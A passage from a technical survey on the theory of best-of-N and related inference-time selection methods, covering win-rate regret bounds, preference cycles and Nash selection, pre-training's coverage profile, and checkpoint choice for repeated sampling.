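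A small pairwise error does not imply a small squared error, or the reverse. Scores that are exactly ten times the true rewards have no pairwise error, but their squared error can be large. Conversely, suppose all the true rewards lie within 0.005 of each other and the reward model adds or subtracts 0.01 at random. The mean squared error is only 0.0001, but a quarter of the comparisons are wrong. Pairwise error therefore penalizes small mistakes heavily when many responses are about equally good, which seems common in open-ended writing.

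### The bound and its proof

For best-of-N, Sriraman and Block prove that

regret ≲ N · ε_pw · log(1/ε_pw) + E_M, with M = N/log(1/ε_pw).

The first term is the loss from reward hacking and grows with N. The second is the loss from missing good responses, and it shrinks as N grows. The proof gives a version with explicit constants, valid for any M of at least 1:

regret ≤ E_M + (M + N) · ε_pw + ½ · e^(−N/M).

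The argument compares the comparator π* with best-of-N by way of a capped comparator, the policy closest to π* among those with no density ratio above M. The regret splits into three differences.

1. The comparator's win rate under r*, minus the capped comparator's win rate under r̂. Capping moves E_M of the probability, which costs at most E_M because win rates lie between 0 and 1. Judging by r̂ instead of r* costs at most M · ε_pw, because the capped policy gives any response at most M times as often as the base policy and so runs into wrong comparisons at most M times as often.
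2. The capped comparator's win rate minus that of best-of-N, both under r̂. As in the bound for expected reward, best-of-N does at least as well under r̂ as a rejection sampler with the same N draws, which could imitate the capped comparator to within ½ · e^(−N/M).
3. The win rate of best-of-N under r̂, minus its win rate under r*. Best-of-N makes any response at most N times as likely, so this difference is at most N · ε_pw.

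In the three-response example from the first section, with ε_pw = 0.001, the bound is the smallest value of E_M + M · ε_pw, up to constants and logarithms.

| M | E_M | M · ε_pw | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.002 | 0.302 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

At M = 5 the sum is about 0.006, although C∞ is 1,000. The bound leaves the rare response uncovered, which adds only 0.001 to the sum. Covering that response would require M = 1,000, where the guarantee is useless. The average coefficient C gives a tighter bound than C∞ but a looser one than E_M. Since E_M is at most C/M, the bound implies a rate of √(C · ε_pw), which is about 0.06 here and has the same form as the optimal rate for expected reward.

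The omitted constants matter. With them included and M = 5, the bound is smallest at N = 23, where it equals 0.034. The bound is also useful only if the reward model is very accurate. If r̂ misorders one pair in ten, N · ε_pw reaches 1 at ten samples and the bound is vacuous.

### Why no selector can do much better

The matching lower bound applies to every selector that picks among scored samples. For any such selector and any allowed error ε below ½, there are rewards and a comparator for which

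regret ≳ the smallest value, over M, of M · ε + E_M.

Like Huang and colleagues, Sriraman and Block use a reward model that gives every response the same score. Because a selector can't favour every response, at least half of the base policy's probability must lie on responses that the selector returns at most twice as often as the base policy does. The adversary picks a set of these responses with total base-policy probability ε and makes them the only good responses. With ε = 0.001, the selector returns a good response at most 0.2% of the time. A comparator that is 100 times as likely as the base policy to return a good response does so 10% of the time, so the win-rate regret is at least 0.049. The formula gives 0.1, which matches up to a constant.

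This is a worst-case result, like the lower bound for expected reward. It shows that no other selector has a guarantee better than best-of-N's by more than a logarithmic factor, but not that best-of-N is the best selector on any particular task.

### Why rare responses matter less

Replacing one output with another changes the win rate by the share of base-policy responses ranked between them, plus half the share tied with either. In the previous section's reward-hacking example, the flashy response ranks second of three, behind the right response, which has a base-policy probability of 1/16. Returning the flashy response instead therefore lowers the win rate by only 0.03, while it lowers the reward by 0.32. Best-of-1,000 makes this mistake 39% of the time, so its win-rate regret is about 0.012, a tenth of its regret in expected reward.

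That example depends on squared error. Overrating a response of probability 1/2,000 by 0.32 adds only 0.00005 to the mean squared error, because the 0.32 is squared and then weighted by the response's probability. But whenever the selector returns that response, the full 0.32 counts toward its regret. With pairwise measures, both the reward model's error and the selector's regret count lost comparisons, so the adversary can't exploit the difference between a squared quantity and an unsquared one.

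A rare response can still be important. If one response in a thousand is right and all the others are equally wrong, finding the right one raises the win rate from just under 0.5 to almost 1. Missing a rare response is harmless only when the selector can choose another that ranks nearly as high.

### Picking at random from the top

Best-of-N still suffers from reward hacking when measured by win rate if N is too large. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that draws N responses, ranks them by r̂ and returns one at random from the top N/M, rounded up. With M = 20 and N = 1,000, it picks from the top 50.

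The rule comes from maximizing the average score minus a penalty, R_max · E_M, where R_max is the highest possible reward and E_M compares the new policy with the base policy. The penalty is zero while every density ratio stays at or below M. Above M, each extra unit of probability adds at least as much to the penalty as it could add to the average score. The best policy therefore gives the highest-scoring responses a ratio of M until their probabilities sum to 1, which happens after the top 1/M of the base policy's distribution.

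More samples do no harm because the pool grows with N. Each draw in the top 50 has a 1 in 50 chance of selection, so no response becomes more than 1,000/50 = 20 times as likely as under the base policy. With a million samples the pool has 50,000 members and the limit is still 20. The guarantee is

regret ≲ E_M + M · ε_pw + 1/N,

about 0.022 in the three-response example before constants. For best-of-1,000 the reward-hacking term alone is 1. In the flashy example, the variant returns the flashy response 1% of the time instead of 39%.

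This safety comes with a lower win rate. With 1,000 samples, the win rate under the reward model r̂ is 0.975 for the variant and 0.999 for ordinary best-of-N. M also needs tuning. If 2% of responses are correct and the reward model is perfect, the top 5% contains more wrong answers than right ones, so the variant with M = 20 succeeds only about 40% of the time on a problem that best-of-1,000 almost always solves. Large N doesn't weaken the variant's guarantee, but an extra sample can still lower its win rate. Going from 20 samples to 21 enlarges the pool from one response to two, and the win rate under r̂ drops from 0.952 to 0.932. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice where protection from large N isn't needed.

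They also prove that the target policy of InferenceTimePessimism, the cautious selector of the previous section, can have a win-rate regret larger than their variant's by any chosen factor. An example in the style of their proof has three responses:

| Response | Base-policy probability | Score r̂ | True reward r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.98 | 0 | 0.5 |
| good | 0.0199 | 0.25 | 1 |
| trap | 0.0001 | 1 | 0 |

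Against a comparator that always gives the good response, the variant with M = 50 and many samples has a regret of 0.005. The cautious selector's target has a regret of 0.02 even at its best β, because its density ratios rise with the score and the trap's score is four times as high. Plain best-of-N has the highest regret of the three, 0.027 at its best N. The result therefore favours the variant and gives no reason to prefer plain best-of-N to the cautious selector.

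### What win rate hides

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) criticizes training methods that maximize the average win rate, because that average doesn't measure how bad the losing responses are. For example, one selector might always return a response at the 99th percentile of the base policy's output, while another returns the very best response 99 times in 100 and the very worst one otherwise. Both have a win rate of about 0.99. If the worst response is just a clumsy paragraph, the two selectors are about equally good, but if it tells a patient to take a lethal dose, the second is far worse. The paper replaces the average with risk measures from finance that give more weight to bad outcomes, and reports better safety win rates with no significant drop in the ordinary win rate.

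Win rate hides large gains in the same way. Imagine a task where the best 1% of responses are worth 1 and the rest are worth between 0 and 0.01. Always returning a response at the 98th percentile gives a win rate less than 0.02 below the maximum, yet it loses almost all the available reward. Sriraman and Block acknowledge this problem and prove that, if rewards have no upper limit, the loss in expected reward can be arbitrarily large while ε_pw and E_M are both close to zero.

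Sriraman and Block reply that for many tasks the size of a reward is an artificial construct. That seems too strong, because in the Bradley–Terry model, the standard account of preference data, the probability of preferring one response rises with the difference in reward. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that under this model many noisy comparisons from one person would reveal how much better that person finds each response. Sriraman and Block discard this information by counting only which response wins. They do have a practical point, since the number of comparisons needed to recover it can grow exponentially with the range of rewards.

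Pooling comparisons from different people makes the information harder to recover. When each user supplies a single comparison, Gölz and colleagues show that no method can reliably maximize average satisfaction, even with unlimited users. If users choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99.3% of the time, there are populations in which every method achieves at most about 40% of the best possible average. Much real preference data may therefore support conclusions about win rates better than those about expected reward. That is a reason to measure win rate, but rare severe harms still matter just as much.

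Win rate also depends on which reward is used to compare outputs. If the reward model that selected the output is also used for the comparison, best-of-N beats the base policy with probability N/(N + 1) when ties are negligible, however bad the reward model is. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) uses this version of win rate to show that a high win rate can accompany a large loss of true reward. This criticism applies to evaluations that reuse the selecting model, but not to the theorems above, which concern comparisons under r*.

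The bounds also depend on the opponent. Public benchmarks often compare outputs with those of a fixed strong model, not with the base policy. For that case, Sriraman and Block assume that the opponent's density ratio against the base policy never exceeds some constant L, and the reward-hacking term grows by a factor of L. They called this kind of uniform coverage condition implausible for the comparator, and they leave open whether it is necessary for the opponent. For their variant, the 1/N term also becomes √(M/N), which is 0.14 instead of 0.001 at M = 20 and N = 1,000.

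Their theorem is compatible with that of Huang and colleagues, because theirs concerns win rate under a limit on pairwise error, while Huang and colleagues' concerns expected reward under a limit on squared error. For right-or-wrong answers, best-of-N is near-optimal by either standard. On graded tasks, win rate seems a reasonable target for choosing among harmless drafts, where a slightly worse pick matters little, but it is a poor target for keeping out rare, dangerous replies.

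### When preferences form a cycle

Win rate as defined above still assumes a true reward r*, which puts all responses in a single order. A group of people may not have such an order. Suppose three people rank responses A, B and C as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives a three-person example with the same cycle, which no reward function can represent. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) stresses that cycles can arise even when every annotator is consistent. Language models, which often serve as judges, also have cyclic preferences. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found more inconsistency in models' choices than random noise around one ordering could explain.

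*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) studies selection without assuming that outputs can be ranked in a single order. It defines the true preference P*(y ≻ y′) as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. The selector has access only to an imperfect preference model P̂, whose error ε_pref is the root-mean-square difference between P̂ and P* on pairs drawn from the base policy.

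With cycles there may be no best response, so the target is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The duality gap measures the distance from that target:

gap(π) = (highest win probability of any policy against π) − (lowest win probability of π against any policy).

The two probabilities add up to 1, so a gap of 0.1 means the strongest opponent wins 55% of the time. In the three-person example, always answering A gives a gap of 1/3, because C beats it two times in three, while picking A, B or C at random gives a gap of zero.

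Their coverage measure, universal coverage or C_uni, is the largest average coverage coefficient that any policy can have. The policy that always gives the base policy's least likely response reaches this maximum, so C_uni is one divided by that response's probability. In the first section's three-response example, C_uni is 1,000,000, C∞ is 1,000 and C is 3.8. Unlike C∞, C_uni depends only on the base policy and not on a chosen comparator.

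The proposed selector, Best-of-Nash, draws N responses, asks the preference model about every pair, computes an equilibrium among the N and samples from it. Hosseini and colleagues prove that

gap ≤ 3 · ε_pref · C_uni, provided N ≥ 4 · log(2/ε_pref) · C_uni.

A faster method that approximates the equilibrium through repeated updates has the same guarantee with 5 in place of 3. Coverage appears without the square root it has in the optimal rate for expected reward because a comparison involves two policies, the selector's and its opponent's, and both may be far from the base policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a factor of up to √C_uni for each policy, and the two factors multiply to C_uni. The maximum is over all policies because the strongest opponent could be any response.

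The lower bound uses an example with K equally likely responses, so C_uni = K. The preference model slightly favours response 1 over each of the others and rates the others as tied. In one possible world, response 1 beats response 2 by more than the model predicts. In another, response 2 narrowly beats response 1. The model is equally inaccurate in both, so the selector cannot distinguish the two worlds and must hedge between them. In at least one of them, the selector's gap is at least ε_pref · C_uni/(2√2). For K = 100 and ε_pref = 0.001, the lower bound is 0.035 and the upper bound is 0.3, and covering 100 responses takes about 3,040 samples.

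This settles how the gap grows with coverage on such problems, but it doesn't show whether a selector must cover every response or only the equilibrium. In both worlds the equilibrium is a single response with probability 1/K under the base model, so the equilibrium policy's C and C∞ also equal K. The upper bound is far too weak for ordinary text. For a 100-word response with two options for each word, C_uni is at least 2^100, or about 10^30.

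Best-of-Nash did well in experiments with far fewer samples than the theorem requires. Hosseini and colleagues drew 64 responses per prompt from an eight-billion-parameter model and had another language model compare the selected outputs with reference answers. On HelpSteer2, a set of general requests, the win rate rose from 44.1% to 68.8%. But a simpler rule, which returns the response with the highest average win probability against the other candidates, reached 67.9%. On the two other datasets it trailed Best-of-Nash by 1.0 and 3.1 points, and with 100 prompts per dataset such gaps could easily be chance. In a diagnostic check, the simpler rule's choice beat every other candidate in 73.8% of the samples, and in those cases the equilibrium is that same response. In a separate test on HelpSteer2, Best-of-Nash beat ordinary best-of-N, which used a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on the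 same data, by 68% to 64%. Cycles may therefore make little difference to most selections in practice, even if they are a serious problem for the theory.

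## The view that pre-training itself supplies the coverage

The guarantees so far take the base policy's coverage as given. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the coverage profile, attribute good coverage to pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. They argue that next-token prediction tends to produce a good coverage profile even when the model's loss over whole texts still looks bad, and they call this the coverage principle.

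Most of their results use the data distribution π_D, the source of the training responses, as the comparator. In this section, Cov_N and the KL divergence compare π_D with the trained model unless stated otherwise.

Users want good answers rather than typical ones, so coverage of the data has to carry over to coverage of correct responses. Suppose 10% of the data's responses to a prompt are correct. A comparator that gives only those responses has a density ratio of 10 against the data, and its Cov_N against the model is at most 10 times the data's Cov_(N/10). If the data's Cov_10 is 0.001, the correct comparator's Cov_100 is at most 0.01. With a perfect reward model, best-of-N has a regret of at most Cov_M + ε once N reaches 2M · log(1/ε), provided Cov_M is at most ½. In the example, with M = 100 and ε = 0.01, about 920 samples keep the regret to at most 0.02.

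Chen and colleagues also prove a converse, that for any model there is a right-or-wrong task on which best-of-N has a regret of at least half of Cov_2N, measured against that task's comparator. This task can differ from model to model, so a model with a poor profile may still do well on the tasks an engineer cares about.

### The pessimistic calculation

Pre-training minimizes cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the training text. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the KL divergence of the data distribution from the model, which is the mean log density ratio. It limits the coverage profile:

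Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e), for N above e.

The reasoning resembles Markov's inequality. If a fraction Cov_N of the data's responses have a log ratio of at least log N, they add at least Cov_N · log N to the mean. The e corrects for responses with negative log ratios, which are more common in the model's output than in the data.

Under this bound, N must be about e^(KL/ε) to bring Cov_N down to ε. A KL divergence of only 0.01 per token adds up to 10 over a 1,000-token response, so reaching ε = 0.1 takes about e^100 samples, more than 10^43. Doubling the length squares the number of samples. If N really had to be this large, repeated sampling would be infeasible for long responses.

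Better training does not easily remove the dependence on length. For a simple class of linear models, Chen and colleagues prove that any method that picks a model from the class can end up with a KL divergence of at least H/(4n), where H is the length and n the number of training examples.

The bound is loose for most models, however, because very different models can have the same mean log ratio. All three models below have a KL divergence of about 10.

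| Where the model falls short | Cov_10 | Cov_100,000 | Smallest N with Cov_N below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every response, by a factor of e^10 | 1 | 0 | about 22,000 |
| One response in 10, by a factor of e^100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | more than 10^43 |
| One response in 100, by a factor of e^1,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

The second model is the worst case the bound must cover. The third model is even further off on the responses it misses, but it misses so few that the loss hardly matters at ε = 0.1.

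### An infinite KL with good coverage

In an extreme example, the data contain two possible responses, a common one with probability 0.999 and a rare one with probability 0.001. The model assigns each response a probability equal to its share of 1,000 training examples. This maximum-likelihood estimate makes the training data as probable as possible, which is also the objective of next-token prediction.

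The probability that the rare response never appears in the training data is 0.999^1,000, or 37%. The model then gives it zero probability, so its density ratio and the KL divergence are infinite. But Cov_N is only 0.001, however large N is, because that is the rare response's true probability. In the other 63% of cases, the rare response appears at least once, so the model gives it at least its true probability and Cov_2 is zero.

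The same argument works for any rare response. If the response is common enough to appear in the data, the model learns roughly how common it is, and if it is too rare for that, missing it adds at most its own small probability to Cov_N. So with probability 1 − δ, Cov_N is at most about log(1/δ)/n for every N of 2 or more, even though the expected KL divergence is infinite at any n.

This is reassuring only if the missed response matters no more than the others. If it is the only correct answer to a question, the model has no chance of getting that question right.

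### The theorem

Chen and colleagues extend this from two responses to general classes of models. Their main theorem assumes that the class contains the data distribution and that training finds the exact maximum-likelihood model. With high probability, for N of at least 8,

Cov_N ≲ C_fine / log N + C_coarse.

Both terms depend on how many meaningfully different models the class contains. Let K(α) be the smallest number of representative distributions such that every model in the class is within α of one of them in log-probability, on every response. Then

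C_fine = the smallest value, over ε, of log K(ε)/n + ε,

C_coarse = (log K(c · log N) + log(1/δ))/n,

where c is a small constant and δ is the allowed chance of failure.

The fine term counts models at high resolution, so even slightly different models count separately. It is a standard measure of how hard a distribution is to learn, but here it is divided by log N, so going from N = 10 to N = 10,000 cuts its contribution to a quarter. The coarse term corresponds to the unseen response in the coin example. It isn't divided by log N, but it counts models at a very low resolution. If c were 1/8 and N were 65,536, one representative could stand for every model within a factor of 4 of it.

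A bound derived from the KL divergence multiplies C_fine by the log of the largest density ratio, which can be proportional to the length of the text. The theorem has no such factor, although its bound can still depend on length through K. For rich model classes, the fine term usually dominates and a larger N helps, while for simple classes the coarse term dominates and the gain is modest. Both terms are needed, because for each there are cases in which maximum likelihood does as badly as the term allows.

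### Why maximum likelihood avoids bad coverage

The proof shows that a model with poor coverage would assign the training data too low a probability for training to select it. A version with a finite list of models illustrates the argument.

Suppose there are 10,000 training examples and a million candidate models, one of which is the data distribution. If a candidate has Cov_1,000 = 0.02, about 200 of the training examples should be responses that it makes at least 1,000 times less likely than the data distribution does, and there will almost certainly be at least 100. Each one lowers the candidate's log-likelihood by at least log 1,000, or 6.9, relative to the data distribution, so 100 of them lower it by at least 690.

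To make up for this, the candidate would have to give the other examples more probability than the data distribution does, but because its probabilities must sum to 1, it can do so on many random examples only by luck. The chance that any of the million candidates with this level of coverage gains more than about 220 is below 1%. The candidate therefore has a lower likelihood than the data distribution and can't be the maximum-likelihood model.

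The argument only requires each badly covered example to have a loss of at least log N. It doesn't matter whether the actual loss is 7, 7,000 or infinite. A bound on the KL divergence would also require an upper limit on those losses, which depends on sequence length.

### Inherent variance as an effective length

For large linear models, the number of distinguishable models can grow with length, so the general theorem no longer gives a bound independent of length. Chen and colleagues therefore prove a separate result for these models, which compute each next-token probability from a weighted sum of fixed features. Real language models do something similar in their last layer, but they also learn the features.

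The result replaces length with the inherent variance σ*². At each position, take the squared distance between the next token's feature vector and its average given the preceding text, then add these up over the response and average over the data. A token that the preceding text fully determines contributes nothing. The bound is

average Cov_N ≲ √(σ*²/(n · log N)) + B²/n,

where B limits the size of the feature vectors.

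Suppose a response has 1,000 tokens, of which 20 are even choices between two options whose feature vectors are 2 apart and the other 980 are certain. Each even choice contributes 1, so σ*² = 20. Ignoring constants, reducing the first term to 0.1 at N = 1,000 takes about 290 training examples. It would take about 14,500 if all 1,000 tokens were even choices. Chen and colleagues expect real text to be closer to the first case, because most tokens are nearly certain given what precedes them. That is plausible for a worked algebra solution, but perhaps less so for a poem. In the worst case, σ*² is proportional to the response's length, so the number of examples needed grows with length too.

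Exact maximum likelihood is also an idealization. Language models learn by many small updates, often in a single pass over the data. Chen and colleagues study the simplest such method, stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size, and construct linear problems on which Cov_N stays at least on the order of H/(T · log N) after T steps, even though σ*² is at most 1. Long responses to some prompts produce very large updates, so the step size must be small. The model then learns slowly from other prompts, which produce small updates.

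When updates are averaged over batches of examples, dividing each update by roughly its own size removes the bound's dependence on length. Chen and colleagues suggest that Adam, an optimizer widely used for language models, may have a similar advantage because it also rescales updates, but they don't prove it.

### The graph-reasoning experiments

Chen and colleagues use synthetic puzzles because comparing KL divergence and coverage directly requires a data distribution with known probabilities. Each prompt lists the connections in a network of numbered points arranged in layers, and gives a start and a goal. The response is a path from the start to the goal that avoids dead ends. Where several valid paths exist, a rule determines which ones the training data use. The models are small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and the best has six layers.

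One experiment varies the length of the path by using networks with 8, 16 or 24 middle layers. The model trains on 512,000 examples. In 94% of the networks, only one path is valid. In 5%, half of the middle layers offer two usable points, and the path in the data follows a rule that depends on whether the numbers of all the usable points are odd or even. The model doesn't learn this rule. In the last 1%, there are 16 valid paths and the one in the data is picked at random, which is also hard for the model to learn. After training, the KL divergence is proportional to the path length, while Cov_16 is about the same at all three lengths.

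A model that learned everything except the odd-even rule, and guessed evenly where that rule applies, would show the same pattern. On the hard 5% of networks, it would give the right path a probability of 1/16, 1/256 or 1/4,096, depending on length. Those networks would add 0.14, 0.28 or 0.42 to the KL divergence, but 0.05 to Cov_16 at every length.

The experiment therefore confirms that the KL divergence can grow with length while coverage stays the same. But the design makes this likely, because the share of hard networks is 6% at every length. If longer problems were also hard more often, as seems common in mathematics, coverage could get worse too. A flat Cov_16 also does not reflect how much harder the missed paths become to find. With even guessing, finding the right path takes an average of 16 samples in the shortest hard networks and 4,096 in the longest.

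Another experiment started with a model trained on a broad mixture of networks, then fine-tuned it, or trained it further, for 50,000 steps on a narrower dataset. In this dataset, 90% of the networks follow one rule and 10% follow the opposite rule. The prompt contains enough information to tell the two kinds apart, but that information is too hard for the model to extract. The KL divergence improved throughout fine-tuning, while the coverage profile improved at first and then got worse.

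The arithmetic of an idealized model shows why. Suppose the model has learned both rules but has no information about which one applies, and compare an even split between them with a split that matches the data.

| Split between the two rules | KL | Cov_4 | pass@4 | pass@12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.69 | 0 | 93.8% | 99.98% |
| 90/10 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 93.4% | 97.2% |

Moving to the 90/10 split halves the KL divergence but makes the minority rule's paths ten times rarer than they should be. With four samples the two splits do almost equally well, but with twelve the even split is clearly better. In the real checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), KL and the coverage profile likewise predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but the coverage profile was the better predictor for large N.

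### Choosing a checkpoint for coverage

Engineers usually choose a checkpoint by its loss on held-out text, which would select the 90/10 split in the example above. Choosing by the coverage profile would be better for repeated sampling, but nobody can compute it for natural text because the data distribution's probabilities are unknown. If a model gives a held-out page a probability of e^(−500), the page may be that unpredictable, in which case the model covers it perfectly. But the page may also be almost certain given its opening, in which case the model's probability is too low by a factor of about e^500. The KL divergence can't be computed for the same reason, although cross-entropy gives an upper limit on it.

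Chen and colleagues propose a tournament that compares checkpoints with each other instead. Each checkpoint's score is the share of held-out responses to which a rival gives at least N times as much probability, using the rival that makes this share largest. The checkpoint with the lowest score wins. At N = 4, the 90/10 model gives the majority rule's paths only 1.8 times as much probability as the 50/50 model does, which is below the threshold, so the 50/50 model scores 0. The 50/50 model gives the minority rule's paths 5 times as much, so the 90/10 model scores 0.1 and loses. In the graph experiment, the tournament also chose checkpoints with better pass@N than the one with the lowest KL divergence.

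The formal guarantee is much weaker than that result. For example, with N = 10,000 in the tournament, one version guarantees that the winner's Cov_1,000,000 is not much worse than the best candidate's Cov_100, with an extra error on the order of 0.01. So the winner could need 10,000 times as many samples as the best candidate to reach similar coverage.

Later work has found that the choice of checkpoint can matter in the same way outside graph puzzles. Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026), in *Beyond Validation Loss*, trained robot-control policies on human demonstrations and measured pass@k from fixed starting positions. Pass@k peaked earlier in training for larger k, and for large k it could fall while single-attempt success was still rising. On a real robot that pushes a T-shaped block, a checkpoint from epoch 46 beat the last one, from epoch 200, by 10% on pass@1 and 20% on pass@5, over 20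 starting positions. They attribute the decline to overfitting, because each policy trains on a small set of demonstrations many times. Language models often train on most of their pre-training text only once, so overfitting may matter less for them.

The evidence for language models is more indirect because it uses pass@k or the results of later training instead of the coverage profile. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compares checkpoints of one model after further training on mathematics. The checkpoint from 4.5 trillion tokens scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the one from 4.9 trillion scored 29.8%. The earlier checkpoint stood out on a set of toy tests that did not measure coverage, so better coverage is only one possible explanation. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that checkpoints with higher pass@k before reinforcement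 learning generally also had higher pass@k after it.

Pass@k may not separate similar checkpoints, though. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compares five fine-tuning checkpoints of a Qwen model over three runs each. Checkpoints with higher pass@1 tended to do worse after reinforcement learning (a rank correlation of −0.75). Those with higher pass@64 tended to do better (0.57), but pass@64 varied only from 0.90 to 0.93.

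### What the theory assumes

The argument that pre-training supplies coverage for a task holds only if the data already cover that task. If only 1 in 1,000 responses in the data is correct, the factor of 10 in this section's first example becomes 1,000, and a data-level profile of 0.001 guarantees nothing. Next-token prediction can pass on the data's coverage, but this argument gives no reason to expect the model to produce good answers that the data almost never contain.

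The main theorem also requires the model class to contain the data distribution, which is unlikely to hold exactly for natural text. Suppose the class contains only two models, and each prompt has two equally common answers. Model A gives one answer a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/2 on 99% of prompts and is exact on the rest. Model B is exact on that 99%, but on the other 1% it gives one answer a probability of 1/2,000. Model B has the lower KL divergence, 0.03 against 0.06, so with enough data maximum likelihood chooses it, even though its density ratios reach 1,000 and A's never exceed 1.5. Chen and colleagues prove that this can happen in general. The tournament doesn't need the data distribution to be among the candidates, and for some well-behaved model classes maximum likelihood is also more robust.

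The user's mix of prompts also has to match the pre-training mix. A coverage profile of 0.01 over the pre-training prompts could mean that the model covers nothing on one kind of prompt that makes up 1% of them. If half of a user's prompts are of that kind, the profile for that user is at least 0.5. Chen and colleagues note that the theory can allow for a mismatch by adding another coefficient, but the guarantee then weakens as the mismatch grows.

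None of the experiments uses natural text, and the results on inherent variance and gradient descent concern linear models. The main theorem is more general, but its count of distinguishable models is probably far too pessimistic to give useful numbers for a large language model. The case for the coverage principle in real models therefore rests on a plausible mechanism and some indirect evidence. The profile may also understate how well a model covers a task, because it treats every wording as a separate response. A version that counts only final answers is never larger.

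## What must be covered: exact texts or acceptable answers

The same model on the same task can have a coverage coefficient of 1.2 or 21,000, depending on which comparator the analyst chooses. Much of the disagreement over how much coverage is needed comes from this choice. A comparator that favors particular wordings gets harder to cover with every added token, while one that only has to give correct answers can be as easy to cover when responses are 10,000 tokens long as when they are ten.

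### How small preferences compound

A text's density ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small per-token differences compound. If the comparator makes each token of a text 1% more likely than the base policy does, the ratio after 1,000 tokens is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. After 2,000 tokens it is about 440 million.

A comparator like this may hardly differ from the base policy. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, each a choice between two options. The base policy picks each option half the time, and the comparator picks one of them 50.5% of the time. C∞ is then about 21,000 because of the one text that takes the preferred option every time, which the comparator writes about once in 10^297 attempts. C is only 1.0001^1000, or about 1.1, and just 2% of the comparator's texts are more than twice as likely under the comparator as under the base policy.

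### Right-or-wrong tasks

Now suppose every response is either correct or wrong, and the base policy is correct with probability p. Take as comparator the base policy restricted to correct responses, which drops the wrong ones and keeps the rest in the same proportions. It gives each correct response y a probability of π_ref(y)/p, so

π*(y)/π_ref(y) = 1/p for every correct y.

The average and the maximum of a constant are both that constant, so C = C∞ = 1/p. The first section's example is the case p = 0.02. The result holds for responses of any length. The base policy may give a particular 1,000-token proof a probability of e^(−500), but the comparator's probability for it is only 1/p times larger, so the improbability of the exact wording cancels in the ratio.

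No comparator that gives only correct responses has a smaller C. For any such policy π, with all sums over correct responses, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

1 = (Σ π(y))² ≤ (Σ π(y)²/π_ref(y)) · (Σ π_ref(y)) = C_π · p,

and so C_π ≥ 1/p. Since C∞ is never below C, the restricted base policy has the smallest possible C∞ too. Insisting on a particular wording can cost a lot. If the correct responses are 1,000 equally likely proofs with a total probability of 0.02, a comparator that always writes the same proof has a C of 50,000 instead of 50, though it is right no more often.

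The analyst can use the easier comparator without weakening the guarantee, because regret depends on the comparator only through its expected reward. Both comparators here are always right, so a selector has the same regret against each, and a bound proved with C = 50 applies to both. Because C∞ is also 50, best-of-N is at no disadvantage.

The two coefficients can still differ if the comparator is sometimes wrong. If it is right with probability q > p, its C can be as low as q²/p + (1 − q)²/(1 − p) and its C∞ as low as q/p. For p = 0.02 and q = 0.5, these are 12.8 and 25, and the gap between them does not grow with length either.

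Length therefore matters only through p, but its effect can be large. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake makes the solution fail. Then p is 0.36 and 1/p is 2.8. With 200 such steps, the errors compound until 1/p is about 28,500. A model that detects and corrects its mistakes can keep p much higher over the same number of steps.

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define "response coverage" as the average of 1/p over prompts, where p is the base policy's probability of giving a best response. With a perfect reward model, the probability that best-of-N fails to return a best response is at most this average divided by N. The average depends heavily on the hardest prompts. If 99 prompts have p = 0.5 and one has p = 0.000001, the average is about 10,000, even though 100 samples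 per prompt would almost certainly include a best response for each of the other 99.

### A correct final answer

Of the things a user might want covered, a correct final answer is the easiest. For this case Chen and colleagues split each response into reasoning and an answer, and define an answer-level coverage profile:

Cov_N^ans = probability, under the data distribution, that the answer's density ratio is at least N.

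An answer's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that reach it. If the training solutions to a problem use algebra and the model uses geometry, Cov_N can be close to 1 while the answer-level profile is zero. Chen and colleagues note that a good answer-level profile is enough for best-of-N when only the answer matters.

They also state that the answer-level profile is never larger than the full one, but this can fail at a fixed N. Suppose the data always reach the same answer, by two derivations that are equally common. The model gives the first derivation 1/80 of its probability in the data and never produces the second. Only the second has a ratio above 100, so Cov_100 is 0.5. The answer itself has a ratio of 160, so its profile at N = 100 is 1. A slightly weaker inequality does hold:

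Cov_N^ans ≤ 2 · Cov_(N/2).

If an answer's ratio is at least N, then derivations with ratios of at least N/2 make up at least half of the probability the data gives that answer. Good coverage of full texts therefore still implies good coverage of answers.

Chen and colleagues suggest that future work develop "semantic" notions of coverage that take account of what the model has learned to represent internally, but they don't define one.

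A final answer can also be easy to guess. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guesses at random has p = 0.001, and 1,024 guesses include the right answer 64% of the time. On a test like this, a high pass@k at large k is weak evidence that the model can solve the problems.

### A correct answer with sound reasoning

If a response must also have sound reasoning, fewer responses are acceptable, so p can only fall. The formula C = C∞ = 1/p still holds, with p now the probability that a response has both a correct answer and sound reasoning.

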